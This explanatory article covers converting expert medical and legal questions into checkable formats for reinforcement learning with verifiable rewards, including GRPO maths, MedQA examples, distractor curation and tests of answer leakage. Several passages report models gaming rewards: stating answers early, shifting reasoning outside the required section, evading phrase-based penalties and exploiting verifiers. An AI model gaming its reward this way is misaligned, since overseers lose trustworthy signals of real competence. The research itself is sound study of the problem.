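# Converting Expert Questions into Checkable Formats for Reinforcement Learning

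## What a reward must be able to check

In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task, the attempt receives a score called the reward, and an update makes higher-scoring behavior more likely next time. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, use it late in training, after the model has learned to write from a very large collection of text. For years the reward came mostly from a second model trained to predict what human raters would prefer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces that second model with a program that compares the language model's final answer with a known one, or runs the code it wrote against a set of tests. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) trace the name to a training recipe called Tülu 3 and the method's popularity to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

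Mathematics and programming have many questions whose answers a program can check. The questions that patients ask doctors, clients ask lawyers, or chemists ask about failed reactions rarely come with a stored answer. To train a model on such work, developers first convert it into something a program can score, usually an exam question. The conversion determines what the model is rewarded for and always omits part of the original work.

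### The training loop

One round of training on one question goes as follows. The model writes several complete responses to the same question. Each response, reasoning and final answer together, is a rollout, and because the model picks its tokens partly at random, the rollouts differ. A verifier, meaning whatever rule or model decides whether an answer is right, compares each final answer with the reference answer stored alongside the question. It gives 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. (A whole set of reference answers is an answer key.) Then comes a comparison inside the group. The group-relative advantage of a rollout is its own reward minus the group's average, divided by the spread of the group's rewards:

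$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, $G$ is the number of rollouts in the group, and std is the standard deviation. The last step updates the model's parameters to make rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

This scheme, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which sampled 64 responses per question. Two more terms in the formula keep training stable. One limits how far a single update can change a token's probability, and the other, the KL penalty, pulls the model back toward an earlier copy of itself. The rewards in *DeepSeekMath* came from a learned model, and later work combined group comparison with verifiable rewards.

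Suppose the model writes eight rollouts and two are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If six are correct, each correct rollout gets +0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73. The rarer outcome gets the advantage of larger magnitude. In the basic version of the method, every token in a rollout receives the same advantage, so the reward for a lucky guess, called a spurious reward, strengthens whatever reasoning came before it.

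Suppose all eight answers are correct. Every reward equals the average, so every numerator is zero and the question's rewards contribute nothing to the update. Eight wrong answers give the same result. (The spread is also zero, so the formula gives 0/0. In practice, developers set the advantage to zero or add a tiny constant to the denominator.) If the objective includes a KL penalty, only its pull toward the earlier copy remains. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares this to a student whose attempts all fail or all succeed, which leaves no difference between attempts to learn from.

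Unanimous groups, in which every rollout passes or every rollout fails, are common. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) gives the chance of one as $p^G + (1-p)^G$, where $p$ is the model's pass rate on the question (the share of rollouts that the verifier accepts) and $G$ is the number of rollouts in the group. With eight rollouts, the chance is under 1% at a pass rate of 0.5, 43% at 0.9, and 92% at 0.99. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system, samples more questions than it needs and discards those with unanimous groups. Another remedy is to score each response against a fixed constant instead of the group's average. Unanimous groups then do produce an update, so the lack of one comes from the comparison with the group's average and not from reinforcement learning in general.

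The reward for a converted expert question has to score some of the model's answers to that question higher than others, so a check is useless if every rollout passes it or every rollout fails it.

### Three formats, and why experts' questions need them

A multiple-choice question has a stem, which is the text of the question, and a list of options. The wrong options are called distractors. The model returns a letter, and the verifier compares that one character with the answer key.

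The reference answer to a short-answer question is a word, phrase or number, and the verifier has to check whether the model's answer means the same thing, for instance whether "heart attack" matches "myocardial infarction".

Exact match is a checking rule that accepts an answer only if its text equals or contains the reference answer after clean-up, such as removing capitals and punctuation. An exact-match question is a short-answer question worded so that this crude rule is enough. Suitable answers include a dose in milligrams, a gene symbol and a statute's article number.

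In mathematics, the crude rule often works because most answers are numbers or expressions that software can test for equality. In programming, tests can check the code in seconds. Medicine has no equivalent test for a treatment plan. The closest is treating the patient, which takes days, can be done only once, and doesn't show whether the patient would have recovered anyway. A legal answer depends on the jurisdiction, the date and facts that the parties dispute. Two competent lawyers can defend opposite answers until a court decides between them, and an appeal court may reverse that decision. Experiments can settle scientific questions, but running one for each of several thousand rollouts would be too expensive. Even when a scientific answer is already known, it tends to be a name or phrase that can be written correctly in many ways.

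Gupta and Joshi report measurements of that last difficulty. In mathematics, rule-based checkers almost never accept a wrong answer, and they accept 86% to 93% of right ones. On general-science questions, they accept only 35% to 58% of right answers. Medicine is probably closer to the second range, because drugs have generic names, brand names and abbreviations.

One response is to use different rewards for different kinds of questions. *Baichuan-M1* (2025), from the Chinese company Baichuan, describes a medical model trained with rule-based rewards on questions with verifiable answers, for which a diagnosis from a textbook or case history can serve as the reference, and with a learned reward model on questions with uncertain answers. The paper gives high reliability as the main advantage of rules. That is fair in comparison with a learned reward model, but a rule can't detect that the textbook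 was wrong or is now out of date.

### Exams as a ready supply

Professional exams are attractive because examiners have already done the conversion. They picked a situation, wrote the options and fixed the key.

MedQA collects questions from professional medical board exams. Its US part, based on the licensing exam for doctors (USMLE), has 10,178 training questions. MedMCQA has about 194,000 four-option questions from entrance exams for postgraduate medical training in India. The Multistate Bar Examination, part of the bar exam in most US states, has 200 four-option questions. JEC-QA has about 26,000 questions from China's national judicial exam, some of which have more than one correct option.

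### One patient, three questions

*MED-RLVR* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), an early attempt to train a small model on MedQA this way, prints one of the training questions in full. A 23-year-old woman who is 22 weeks pregnant has had burning on urination for a day, and it is getting worse despite extra water and cranberry extract. She has no fever, normal blood pressure and pulse, and no tenderness over the kidneys. The question is which treatment is best. The options are (A) ampicillin, (B) ceftriaxone, (C) ciprofloxacin, (D) doxycycline, (E) nitrofurantoin and (F) none of the above, and the reference answer is E.

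The answer key mostly agrees with current guidance. The UK's guideline body, NICE, makes nitrofurantoin the first choice for a lower urinary infection in pregnancy, for seven days, provided the kidneys work well enough and the woman is not close to term. In *Urinary Tract Infections in Pregnancy*, a lecture on the American guidance, the obstetrician Paul Wendel (2024) also lists it as a first-line drug. He warns that patients with G6PD deficiency, an inherited enzyme disorder, should not take it, because it can destroy their red blood cells. He also warns that it does not reach adequate levels in kidney tissue, so a doctor who suspects a kidney infection should choose another drug. This is why the question stem mentions a normal temperature and no kidney tenderness.

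Other drugs are acceptable too. The European urologists' association, EAU (2026), says doctors can consider penicillins, cephalosporins, fosfomycin or nitrofurantoin in pregnancy, and trimethoprim after the first trimester. NICE lists cephalexin, a cephalosporin, as a second choice. In Muñoz's Merck Manual entry, *Urinary Tract Infection in Pregnancy* (updated July 2026), cephalexin is the usual first choice, and nitrofurantoin is for cases where the urine culture points to it or other drugs are hard to get. A candidate who had learned from that entry could make a decent case for option F.

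Option A, ampicillin, has a milder version of the same problem. It is a poor first choice because Wendel reports 39% to 48% resistance to ampicillin and amoxicillin. But NICE allows amoxicillin, a close relative, once a culture shows that the bacteria are susceptible. The answer key marks A wrong without a similar exception.

As an open consultation, the same case starts with a woman writing that she is 22 weeks pregnant, that it has burned when she urinates since yesterday, and that she wants to know what to take. A good reply first has to ask whether she has a fever or pain in her side, which the exam's stem states. It also has to ask about drug allergies, kidney function, G6PD deficiency and recent antibiotics, which the stem leaves out. NICE recommends sending a urine sample for culture before treatment starts, reviewing the drug when the results arrive, and reassessing her if she is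 no better within 48 hours. The American obstetricians' recommendations, as summarized in Guideline Central's *Urinary Tract Infections in Pregnant Individuals* (2023), call for five to seven days of a targeted antibiotic and leave open whether to repeat the culture afterwards. String comparison cannot score all this, so grading the reply takes a clinician, or a model working through a rubric (a list of criteria with points).

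The short-answer version keeps the stem, deletes the options and asks which antibiotic she should receive. The reference answer is "nitrofurantoin". An exact-match rule rewards that word and rejects "Macrobid", a brand name for the same drug. A rule that checks only whether the answer contains the word also accepts "anything except nitrofurantoin".

The multiple-choice version rewards the letter E. Zhang and colleagues' rule gives 1 for the right letter, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for a response that breaks the required layout. (They trained with an older algorithm, PPO, that uses a second network in place of the group average. Under group comparison the −1 would have an odd side effect: if eight rollouts are all wrong and one of them also breaks the layout, the seven tidy wrong answers each get a positive advantage of 0.38.)

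| Version | What the model must produce | What earns the reward | What stops mattering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open consultation | Questions, a plan, advice on what to watch for | A judgment by a clinician, or by a model with a rubric | Whatever the judge or rubric omits |
| Short answer | The name of one drug | "Nitrofurantoin" | Allergies, G6PD, culture, dose, duration, follow-up; cephalexin scores zero |
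| Multiple choice | One letter | "E" | All of the above, and recalling the drug without seeing it listed |

In the multiple-choice version, the examiners made the question checkable by leaving out most of the other good answers, including cephalexin and fosfomycin. A model can't lose its reward by naming one of these, so the key is much easier to defend than in the short-answer version.

These omissions affect what the model learns. Suppose that in the short-answer version, four of eight rollouts end in nitrofurantoin, three in cephalexin and one in doxycycline, which doctors avoid in pregnancy. The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the nitrofurantoin rollouts get an advantage of +1 and the other four get −1. The update therefore discourages cephalexin, a reasonable prescription, as strongly as doxycycline, a harmful one. If one of the nitrofurantoin rollouts also mentions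 G6PD and asks for a culture, it gets the same +1 as the other three. The reward doesn't discourage this habit, so it may survive, but the reward doesn't encourage it either.

People who grade answers by hand can also judge them by the standards of an exam. Moëll, Sand Aronsson and Akbar (2025), in *Medical reasoning in LLMs*, gave DeepSeek-R1 this same case in a four-option version, and the model correctly picked nitrofurantoin. They listed the time it spent on cephalexin as one of the weaknesses in its reasoning. Considering cephalexin is wasted effort in an exam that doesn't offer it as an option, but it would be part of a doctor's job.

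### The order of decisions

A builder who starts from questions like this one has to settle the following, roughly in this order:

1. Choose a format for each kind of question.
2. Rewrite existing questions into that format, or generate new ones from textbooks and papers.
3. Pick a verifier and measure how often it errs.
4. Audit the answer key.
5. Look for questions that the model already met in earlier training.
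6. Filter the pool, so that fewer groups come out unanimous.
7. Decide what to do with questions that have several defensible answers.
8. Test the trained model on open work.

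## Training on multiple-choice questions: guessing and elimination

The easiest way to turn a multiple-choice exam question into training material is to use it unchanged. The options stay in the prompt, and the verifier only has to compare letters. This comparison is almost never wrong, because the verifier doesn't have to account for synonyms, brand names or spelling variations. But it doesn't show how the model arrived at the letter.

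### What luck does to an update

If a model guesses at random on a four-option question in each of eight rollouts, all eight answers are wrong with probability $0.75^8$, about 10%, so about 90% of such groups contain at least one correct answer. For a ten-option question, the share is $1-0.9^8$, or 57%. If exactly one of the eight is correct, its advantage is +2.65 and each wrong response gets −0.38, so the update reinforces the lucky response, including any false statements about anatomy or case law in it.

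Guessing also makes it harder to spot questions that are too hard. On an open question far beyond the model's ability, all eight rollouts fail and the group contributes nothing to training. If the same question has four options, guessing gives a pass rate of 25%, and nine in ten groups produce an update unrelated to medicine or law.

Over many questions, the effect of random guessing mostly averages out, because a given piece of bad reasoning comes before right and wrong answers at the rates expected by chance. Random guessing therefore slows training down more than it misdirects it. Elimination is a bigger problem because it beats chance. In the MedQA question about the pregnant woman with a urinary infection, a model that knows only that doctors avoid ciprofloxacin and doxycycline in pregnancy can cross out two of the six options. If it also knows that ceftriaxone is an injection and that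 many bacteria resist ampicillin, only nitrofurantoin and "none of the above" remain. Guessing between them earns the reward half the time, even if the model knows nothing about nitrofurantoin. Doctors do reason by exclusion, and each of those facts is worth having, but the method only works with a short list of options written in advance, which a doctor seeing a patient isn't given.

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), a study of shortcuts on science benchmarks, conjectures that such habits come from rewarding only the final answer. Under that reward, guessing an answer and checking it is always better than giving up, and an answer the model searched for earns as much as one it derived. Nobody has yet tested the conjecture with a controlled training run. On a four-option multiple-choice question, though, a random letter earns 0.25 on average, while "I don't know" earns 0.

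### Six stages on a medical exam

Zhang and colleagues tracked this kind of training from start to finish in Qwen2.5-3B, a small model (3 billion parameters) that had not been trained to follow instructions. They ran it through the MedQA questions ten times, rewarding correct answer letters and penalizing formatting errors. For comparison, they trained the same model with supervised learning on questions paired with their correct answers. The two versions scored about the same on MedQA's test questions. On 818 health questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice benchmark that mostly offers ten options, the reinforcement-learning version was about 8 points more accurate.

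They took this gap as a sign that reinforcement learning had produced more robust reasoning, while the supervised version had learned shortcuts. That may be right, but the supervised version answered with only a letter, while the reinforcement learning version wrote out some reasoning first. Part of the 8-point gap could therefore come from being able to reason during the test.

The responses went through six stages during training:

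1. The model ignores the required layout and writes short, unstructured answers.
2. It adopts the layout but is wordy.
3. It keeps to the layout and reasons more briefly.
4. It gives the answer at the start of its reasoning, and the reasoning shrinks sharply. For a man with itchy, watery eyes, it names ketotifen eye drops in one sentence and then picks the letter B.
5. It writes step-by-step reasoning in front of the section meant for reasoning, and responses get longer again.
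6. It moves the reasoning back where it belongs and keeps it short, though some responses still show the earlier tricks.

The reward doesn't directly favor stage 4, since a letter earns the same 1 with or without reasons. Zhang and colleagues suspect that stage 4 arises because the list of candidates is short, so some rollouts that name an answer at once are right, and training strengthens them. Their algorithm, PPO, may have contributed. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the technical report on the reasoning model of that name, notes that PPO applies its KL penalty to every token and so may penalize long responses. Under such a penalty, sentences that don't raise the chance of the right letter only add to the penalty.

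Even the tidy reasoning of stage 3 can be thin. One printed example asks which drug to add to aspirin for a 65-year-old man with hypertension, asthma and chest pain. The response recommends clopidogrel and beta-blockers, then dismisses each of the other four options as "not the best choice for this patient", including propranolol, which is a beta-blocker. The obvious reason to avoid propranolol is the man's asthma, which the response never mentions. If clopidogrel is the keyed answer, this rollout gets the same reward as one with a sound explanation.

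Zhang and colleagues tried to fix the reward. Penalizing wrong answers lowered accuracy slightly and made early answers more common. Penalizing early answers also failed, because the model gave the answer away in other wordings. They saw similar patterns in a 7-billion-parameter model. They did not see the self-checking that reinforcement learning had brought out in mathematics, and suggested that exam questions may require less reasoning.

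Tarek and Beheshti (2025) tried another penalty in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*. Their reward subtracts up to 0.5 if the reasoning section resembles a list of phrases such as "the correct answer is", and a fixed amount if too many words come before that section. They trained two 3-billion-parameter models on 1,000 MedQA questions, then tested them on 200 questions from MedQA and 200 health questions from MMLU-Pro. With Qwen2.5-3B, adding the penalties cut violations from 23% to 5% on MedQA and from 45% to 20% on the health questions. With Llama-3.2-3B, violations fell from 11% to 6% on MedQA but rose from 32% to 36% on the health questions, where accuracy dropped from 20% to 15%.

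Those results are hard to interpret, partly because the samples are small. The penalty and the violation count also relied on the same kind of phrase list and word limit, so a model that had found a new wording would have appeared to stop the behavior. The penalty is also mild. A correct answer stated at the start still scores at least 0.5 if the format is otherwise fine, while careful reasoning that ends in a wrong letter scores 0.

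### Changing the wrong options

Penalties act on the look of a response. The alternative is to change the question so that bad reasoning stops leading to the right letter. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, start from a formula for how often it does:

$$P(\text{right letter} \mid \text{flawed reasoning}) = (1-\lambda)\,s + \frac{\lambda}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of options, $\lambda$ is the weight of pure guessing, and $s$ is the chance that flawed reasoning still favors the right option, usually because the distractors are easy to rule out. Multiplying the result by the share of rollouts with flawed reasoning gives the rate of spurious rewards.

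Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.5, $s$ is 0.4 and there are four options. Flawed reasoning then ends in the right letter 32.5% of the time (0.2 from the systematic part and 0.125 from guessing). Adding six options lowers this to 25% if $s$ stays the same. Keeping four options but writing distractors that lower $s$ to 0.1 gives 17.5%. If 60% of rollouts contain flawed reasoning, the rates of spurious rewards are 19.5%, 15% and 10.5%. These inputs are invented, and nobody can observe $\lambda$ and $s$ separately in a real model. The formula is mainly useful for showing that extra options shrink only the guessing term, unless one of them is tempting.

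Guo and colleagues first tested the number of options. They took 9,417 ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro, set 1,413 aside for testing, and made versions with two, four, six and eight options by removing distractors at random. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B with GRPO on each version, then tested every trained model on every version. After two-option training, Llama scored 80.3% on the two-option test and 52.4% on the ten-option test. After ten-option training, it scored 77.0% and 58.6% on the same tests. On all five tests, Llama did best when the number of options in training matched the test. Qwen followed this pattern with two exceptions. Averaged over the five tests, though, training with four, six, eight or ten options made little difference to Llama, which scored between 65.5% and 66.1%.

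Training on two-option questions carried over poorly to ten-option questions, partly because the models kept choosing A and B too often when the options ran to J. It also raised the score of a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, by 4.3 points on the two-option test but only 0.3 on the ten-option test. Mixing different option counts in the training set is a reasonable precaution, since it came within half a point of the best single count for both smaller models.

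If performance falls this much when the number of options rises from two to ten, it may fall further when there are no options. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) provide evidence from supervised training in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*. They wrote 11,842 exam questions in multiple-choice, true/false, fill-in-the-blank and open formats. Training on multiple choice alone mainly raised multiple-choice accuracy and left the share of questions that a model could answer in all four formats largely unchanged. Training on all four raised that share from 12.1% to 19.6% for one model, GLM4-9B. Reinforcement learning might give different results, but there is no obvious reason to expect that.

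### Strong and weak distractors

Guo and colleagues define a distractor's strength as the share of a model's wrong responses that choose it, which they estimated from eight sampled responses per question. They then cut each MMLU-Pro question down to the right answer and one distractor, trained on these two-option questions, and tested on questions with ten options.

| Distractor kept in training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2-7B |
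|---|---|---|
| Weakest for the model itself | 49.4% | 39.9% |
| Chosen at random | 52.4% | 46.7% |
| Strongest for the model itself | 53.2% | 47.0% |
| Strongest for DeepSeek-V3.1 | 51.1% | 46.4% |

They conclude that strong distractors make even two-option questions worth training on, but their results support the narrower claim that weak distractors do harm. Weak distractors lowered scores by 3 points for Llama and 7 for Qwen, while the strongest distractor beat a random one by less than a point. Distractors that fooled DeepSeek-V3.1, a far larger model, were slightly worse than random ones, probably because a small model makes different mistakes.

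The training curves show how weak distractors do harm. The share of questions that every rollout answered correctly rose quickly, and the responses got shorter. A question contributes nothing to the update when all its rollouts get the same result, so the model had fewer and fewer questions to learn from. It was also learning to skip the reasoning.

From this, Guo and colleagues built a procedure called Iterative Distractor Curation, which rewrites the wrong options and leaves the stem and the correct answer alone:

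1. The model that is about to undergo training answers the question several times, giving only a letter. Distractors that it never picks go out.
2. A generator, by default the larger Qwen2.5-32B, writes new distractors for the empty slots.
3. A checking prompt rejects any candidate that means the same as the correct answer.
4. The model answers again with the new candidates in place, and those that it picks at least once stay. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the slots are full.
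5. From then on, the generator writes one challenger at a time. The challenger replaces the weakest distractor only if it proves stronger.
6. After seven rounds, the program keeps the version with the most working distractors and, among equals, the one with the lowest pass rate. Original distractors fill any slots that are still empty.

For about 10,000 MedQA questions, the seven rounds took an hour and a half on eight H200 processors, compared with 18 to 20 hours for training. The generator doesn't have to be large, because average accuracy was about the same when the small models wrote their own distractors.

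Step 3 matters because the model may have a good reason to pick a distractor. On 5,000 questions, the check caught 652 candidates that were the correct answer under another name, such as "thiamine" for "vitamin B1". It doesn't catch a different answer that is also defensible. Suppose the generator offers cephalexin for the pregnant woman's infection. A model with sound knowledge would often pick it, so it would count as a strong distractor. The check would let it through because the prompt rejects only candidates that mean the same thing as the correct answer, and cephalexin is a different drug from nitrofurantoin. Training would then push the model away from a reasonable prescription.

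The paper's one worked example, a heart-attack patient with a new murmur, gives little reassurance. The printed distractors are the same before and after curation, presumably by mistake. One of the generator's rationales also attributes the correct murmur to a leaking mitral valve, although the extra oxygen in the patient's pulmonary artery points to a hole between the ventricles.

### What fewer spurious rewards bring

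Guo and colleagues counted spurious rewards by having DeepSeek-V3.1 judge the reasoning and the answer in sampled responses, then having people verify its judgments. Going from two options to ten on MMLU-Pro cut the spurious rate from 0.241 to 0.095 in a sample of 400 pairs of responses. Curated distractors on MedQA cut it from 0.260 to 0.110 in a sample of 200 pairs.

Both rates fell by more than half, but the effect on exam scores is less clear. Ten-option training beat two-option training by 2.7 points for Llama, averaged over the five MMLU-Pro tests, but made almost no difference for Qwen (58.8% against 58.9%). The benefit may be in the reasoning, which these tests don't measure.

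There is also a theoretical argument for lowering the rate before training begins. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) simulates a much simpler learner whose verifier accepts some wrong responses. When these responses started at a share of 0.1, correctness and reward rose together. At 0.3, correctness rose at first and then fell. At 0.5, it fell throughout, even as the verifier's reward grew. These thresholds are specific to the toy model and don't carry over to a language model on MedQA. If the pattern holds, however, repairing distractors before training should work better than adding a penalty after wrong but accepted responses have become common.

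Guo and colleagues also compared curated questions with the original ones and with three ways of converting them to short answers. All versions came from MedQA's training questions. The scores are average accuracy on five medical benchmarks:

| Training questions | Qwen2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (model before training) | 39.39% | 48.63% |
| Original multiple choice | 40.89% | 49.45% |
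| Options deleted from every question | 40.83% | 50.46% |
| Options deleted, unsuitable questions dropped | 40.89% | 50.91% |
| Reworded as short-answer by a model | 40.36% | 50.49% |
| Multiple choice with curated distractors | 42.62% | 51.90% |

The paper's headline gains from curation, 3.23 and 3.27 points, are measured against no training. The gains are 1.73 and 2.45 points over training on the original questions, and 1.73 and 0.99 points over the best conversion.

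The choice of tests slightly favors curation, because four of the five benchmarks are multiple-choice and the option-count experiments had already shown how much it helps to train in the test's format. The fifth, PubMedQA, asks for short answers. On it, Llama scored 77.6% after curation and between 78.3% and 78.8% after the three conversions, a difference Guo and colleagues attribute to format. By the same reasoning, the format of the other four benchmarks would favor curation. However, Qwen did best with curated questions even on PubMedQA.

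The 1.73-point gain from curation is probably more than noise, since curation's average varied by only about a quarter of a point between three repeated runs. But those runs don't confirm the size of the gain, because the averages reported for the original questions, 39.33% and 48.59%, match the models' scores before training rather than the 40.89% and 49.45% in the main comparison.

All these models are small and date from 2024. Qwen2.5-14B, the largest one tested, scored 1.2 points higher on the medical benchmarks when trained with distractors it wrote itself than with the original questions. On MMLU-Pro's law questions, it improved from 68.3% to 71.1%, a difference of roughly three questions on a test set of about 100. It is unclear whether curation would help a much stronger model, which may easily rule out most generated distractors.

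### Keep the options, convert the questions or drop them

Developers disagree about what to do with the options. DeepSeek kept them in the 22,000 science questions that its report lists among the reinforcement-learning data for DeepSeek-R1. Each question had four to eight options, and the model was rewarded for choosing the correct one. Chemistry makes up 46.5% of the questions, biology 30.7% and physics 15.5%. The remaining 7.3%, about 1,600 questions, covers other subjects such as health and medicine. For mathematics, the same model had to produce a number, an expression or an equation. DeepSeek thus relied on options in subjects where free answers are hard to compare by rule. AlphaMed, a medical model, was also trained on exam questions with their options in place.

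Some builders create answer options where none existed. *BioAlchemy* (2026) generates multiple-choice questions from biology papers. *OmniReasoner* (2026), a project on long videos, turns open questions into four-option ones. Its prompt specifies options within 10% to 15% of one another in length, because test-takers often guess by comparing lengths. A second model then helps discard questions that it can answer without the video.

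Other developers consider multiple-choice questions unsafe for training. Du, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, excluded multiple-choice and true/false questions because wrong reasoning can reach the right answer. They also dropped any other question whose answer a model could guess within eight tries without reasoning. ByteDance's *Seed-Thinking-v1.5* (2025) describes converting multiple-choice questions into fill-in-the-blank or short-answer ones to rule out guessing. *FEVO* (2025), a paper on a financial model, describes the same conversion as a way to prevent reward hacking and claims that it eliminates the problem. That claim is too strong because a model can also exploit the verifier that checks its open answers, a weakness ByteDance reports in its own simpler verifier.

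Some of NVIDIA's results are hard to reconcile with either position. In *NEMOTRON-CROSSTHINK*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on one data source at a time. Training on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU, a broad academic exam, lowered the average over seven benchmarks from 44.75% to 34.78%. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, fell from 48.3% to 22.0%, and even accuracy on MMLU's own test fell by more than 4 points. The multiple-choice format can't be the whole explanation, because training on their own generated questions, which were also multiple-choice, raised the average slightly, to 45.65%, and accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 45.0% to 52.4%. In a separate comparison, putting every question in open form beat a mixture of formats by 1.21%, after they had discarded questions that made no sense without their options.

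The two sides mostly agree that answer options let lucky guesses earn rewards, but they disagree about the drawbacks of removing them. A letter check rewards some bad reasoning, at a rate of about a quarter in Guo and colleagues' samples before any repair. A rule that reads short answers fails to reward some good ones, and Gupta and Joshi's figures suggest that on general science it can miss more than half of them. A better verifier misses fewer, which may be why ByteDance, with a model as its verifier, was able to convert its questions, while DeepSeek used letters for science. In Guo and colleagues' comparison, conversion gained between 1.0 and 1.5 points over the original questions for Llama and nothing for Qwen. With gains that small, a poor verifier could easily do more harm than the guessing that conversion was meant to prevent.

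## Testing whether the options give away the answer

Whether to keep a question's options depends partly on how much they reveal about the answer, which a builder can measure before training. The simplest measure is choices-only accuracy, or how often a model picks the right option when the stem is hidden. If there are four options and they reveal nothing, this should be about 25%. Five other tests each change something else about the question.

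| Test | What the model sees | What the test isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the stem | Only the options | Information in the options themselves |
| Shuffle the options | The same content in a new order | Sensitivity to position |
| Force the key into each position | The right option at A, then at B, C and D | Recognition of content, with position preference canceled out |
| Replace the right option with "none of the above" | The original wrong options and "none" | Whether the model can reject every wrong option, or settles for the least bad one |
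| Remove the options | Only the stem | Recall without a list |
| Reason first | The stem, then the options once the reasoning is finished | Solving the problem, as opposed to choosing from a list |

### A judges' exam with the questions hidden

In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) ran the hidden-stem test on 11,990 four-option questions that Ukraine's judicial qualification commission published with an official key. One question asks what a child under 14 may do independently, and two of its options are "perform minor everyday transactions" and "perform various everyday transactions". Anyone who remembers that the Civil Code uses the word "minor" can choose between them without reading the question.

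Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, answered each question eight times, with the stem hidden and the options in random order. It was right 38.3% of the time. Its correct answers were concentrated in certain questions. It got 1,419 questions right all eight times, when fewer than one would be expected by chance, and 3,517 wrong all eight times. Simple cues explain little of this. Always choosing the longest option scores 27.8%, and searching Ukrainian legislation for the options' opening words scores 12.8%.

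Ovcharov then dropped the questions that Haiku had answered correctly in at least five of the eight trials, along with a few that had too many unreadable replies. On the remaining 8,128 questions, Haiku's accuracy was only 20.4% when it was shown just the answer choices. GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, still got 51.5% of them right from the choices alone.

Raw scores like these need a correction for position habit, a model's tendency to favor certain letters whatever the options say. The habit alone earns

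$$\text{habit score} = \sum_j q_j\,g_j$$

where $q_j$ is the share of the model's answers that fall on position $j$ and $g_j$ is the share of questions with the key there. Llama 3.1 8B answers A on 92% of the filtered questions, and the key is at A on 29% of them. Its habit score is therefore 28.7%, which accounts for nearly all of its 29.2%.

| Model | Stem hidden | Habit score | Excess (points) | Stem shown (sample of up to 400) |
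|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% | 25.0% | +26.5 | 95.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% | 23.8% | +8.1 | 74.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 25.7% | 24.2% | +1.5 | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2% | 28.7% | +0.5 | 42.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.4% | 24.7% | −4.3 | 57.5% |

Four of the 18 models that took no part in the filtering had an excess of 8 points or more: the two at the top of the table, Gemini 3.1 Pro (+24.0), and GPT-5.4 (+10.5). The others stayed within about 3 points of their habit score. The bank has been public since July 2024, so models could have memorized its questions, but Ovcharov probed for this and found no sign that it explains the excess.

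A second check is to put the key in each position in turn, which Ovcharov did with three models on 400 of the filtered questions. If a model ignores the content of the options, its accuracy with the key at A is the rate at which it picks A, and likewise for the other letters. Those four rates add up to 100%, so the four accuracies average 25% however strongly the model prefers one letter. Sonnet 4.6 strongly favored some positions, with 12.2% accuracy when the key was at A and 65.0% when it was at D. But its four accuracies averaged 36%, so it was also using the content of the options. GPT-5.6 had almost no position preference and averaged 50%.

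Shuffling therefore corrects only for a model's habit of favoring certain answer positions. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed et al., 2026) describes a strict version called CircularEval, which counts a four-option question as correct only if the model gets it right in all four rotations of the options. Random guessing then has a 1 in 256 chance of success, but a model that recognizes the wording of a statute still passes.

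### Two repairs and a format that doesn't leak

Ovcharov also tried replacing the distractors with real law, taken from the correct answers to other questions in the same specialty. On 197 questions, Sonnet 4.6's choices-only accuracy fell from 38.6% to 16.8%, well below chance, while its accuracy with the stem fell only from 79.2% to 74.6%. On these numbers, Ovcharov exaggerates in arguing that the new set is as exploitable as the old one because a test-taker could invert the model's choice. Ruling out Sonnet's pick and guessing among the other three options would be right only 27.7% of the time. The more serious worry is that the borrowed distractors resembled one another and the correct answer stood out, which a model could learn to look for.

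Distractors written by a model may make the answer easier to guess. Without the stem, Sonnet 4.6 scored 38.1% on questions whose distractors it had written, compared with 27.4% on the human-written originals. With only 113 questions, the difference could be due to chance, but it is still worth repeating the hidden-stem test after any automatic rewriting of distractors, including the curation that Guo and colleagues use before training.

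One legal benchmark, LEXam, which is drawn from Swiss university law exams, passed without any repair. With the stem hidden, GPT-5.6 and Sonnet 4.6 both scored 22.8% on its 1,655 four-option questions. Every option just refers to numbered statements in the stem, such as "i and iii", so the options contain no legal content.

That format defeats the hidden-stem test, but it doesn't stop elimination once the stem is visible. A model that identifies statement ii as false can eliminate every option containing ii without determining whether the other statements are true. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues, 2026) removed these options and asked models to list the true statements. On Poland's final exam for medical graduates, the best model's score (Qwen3.5-122B) fell from 84.0% to 62.8%. Part of the fall is due to the larger number of possible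 answers, since three statements allow eight possible lists and the original question had only five options.

### Changing the options while the stem stays visible

Lasik and colleagues tested 21 models on a collection of more than 38,000 Polish medical exam questions, about two-thirds of which they could alter. One alteration replaced the right option with "none of the answers is correct". With this change, Qwen3.5-122B's score on a medical exam fell from 88.3% to 52.8%, and Llama 3.3 70B's fell from 78.4% to 12.6%. Across the alterations that kept a fixed answer key, Qwen3.5-122B lost about 28 points on the English exams and 31 on the Polish ones.

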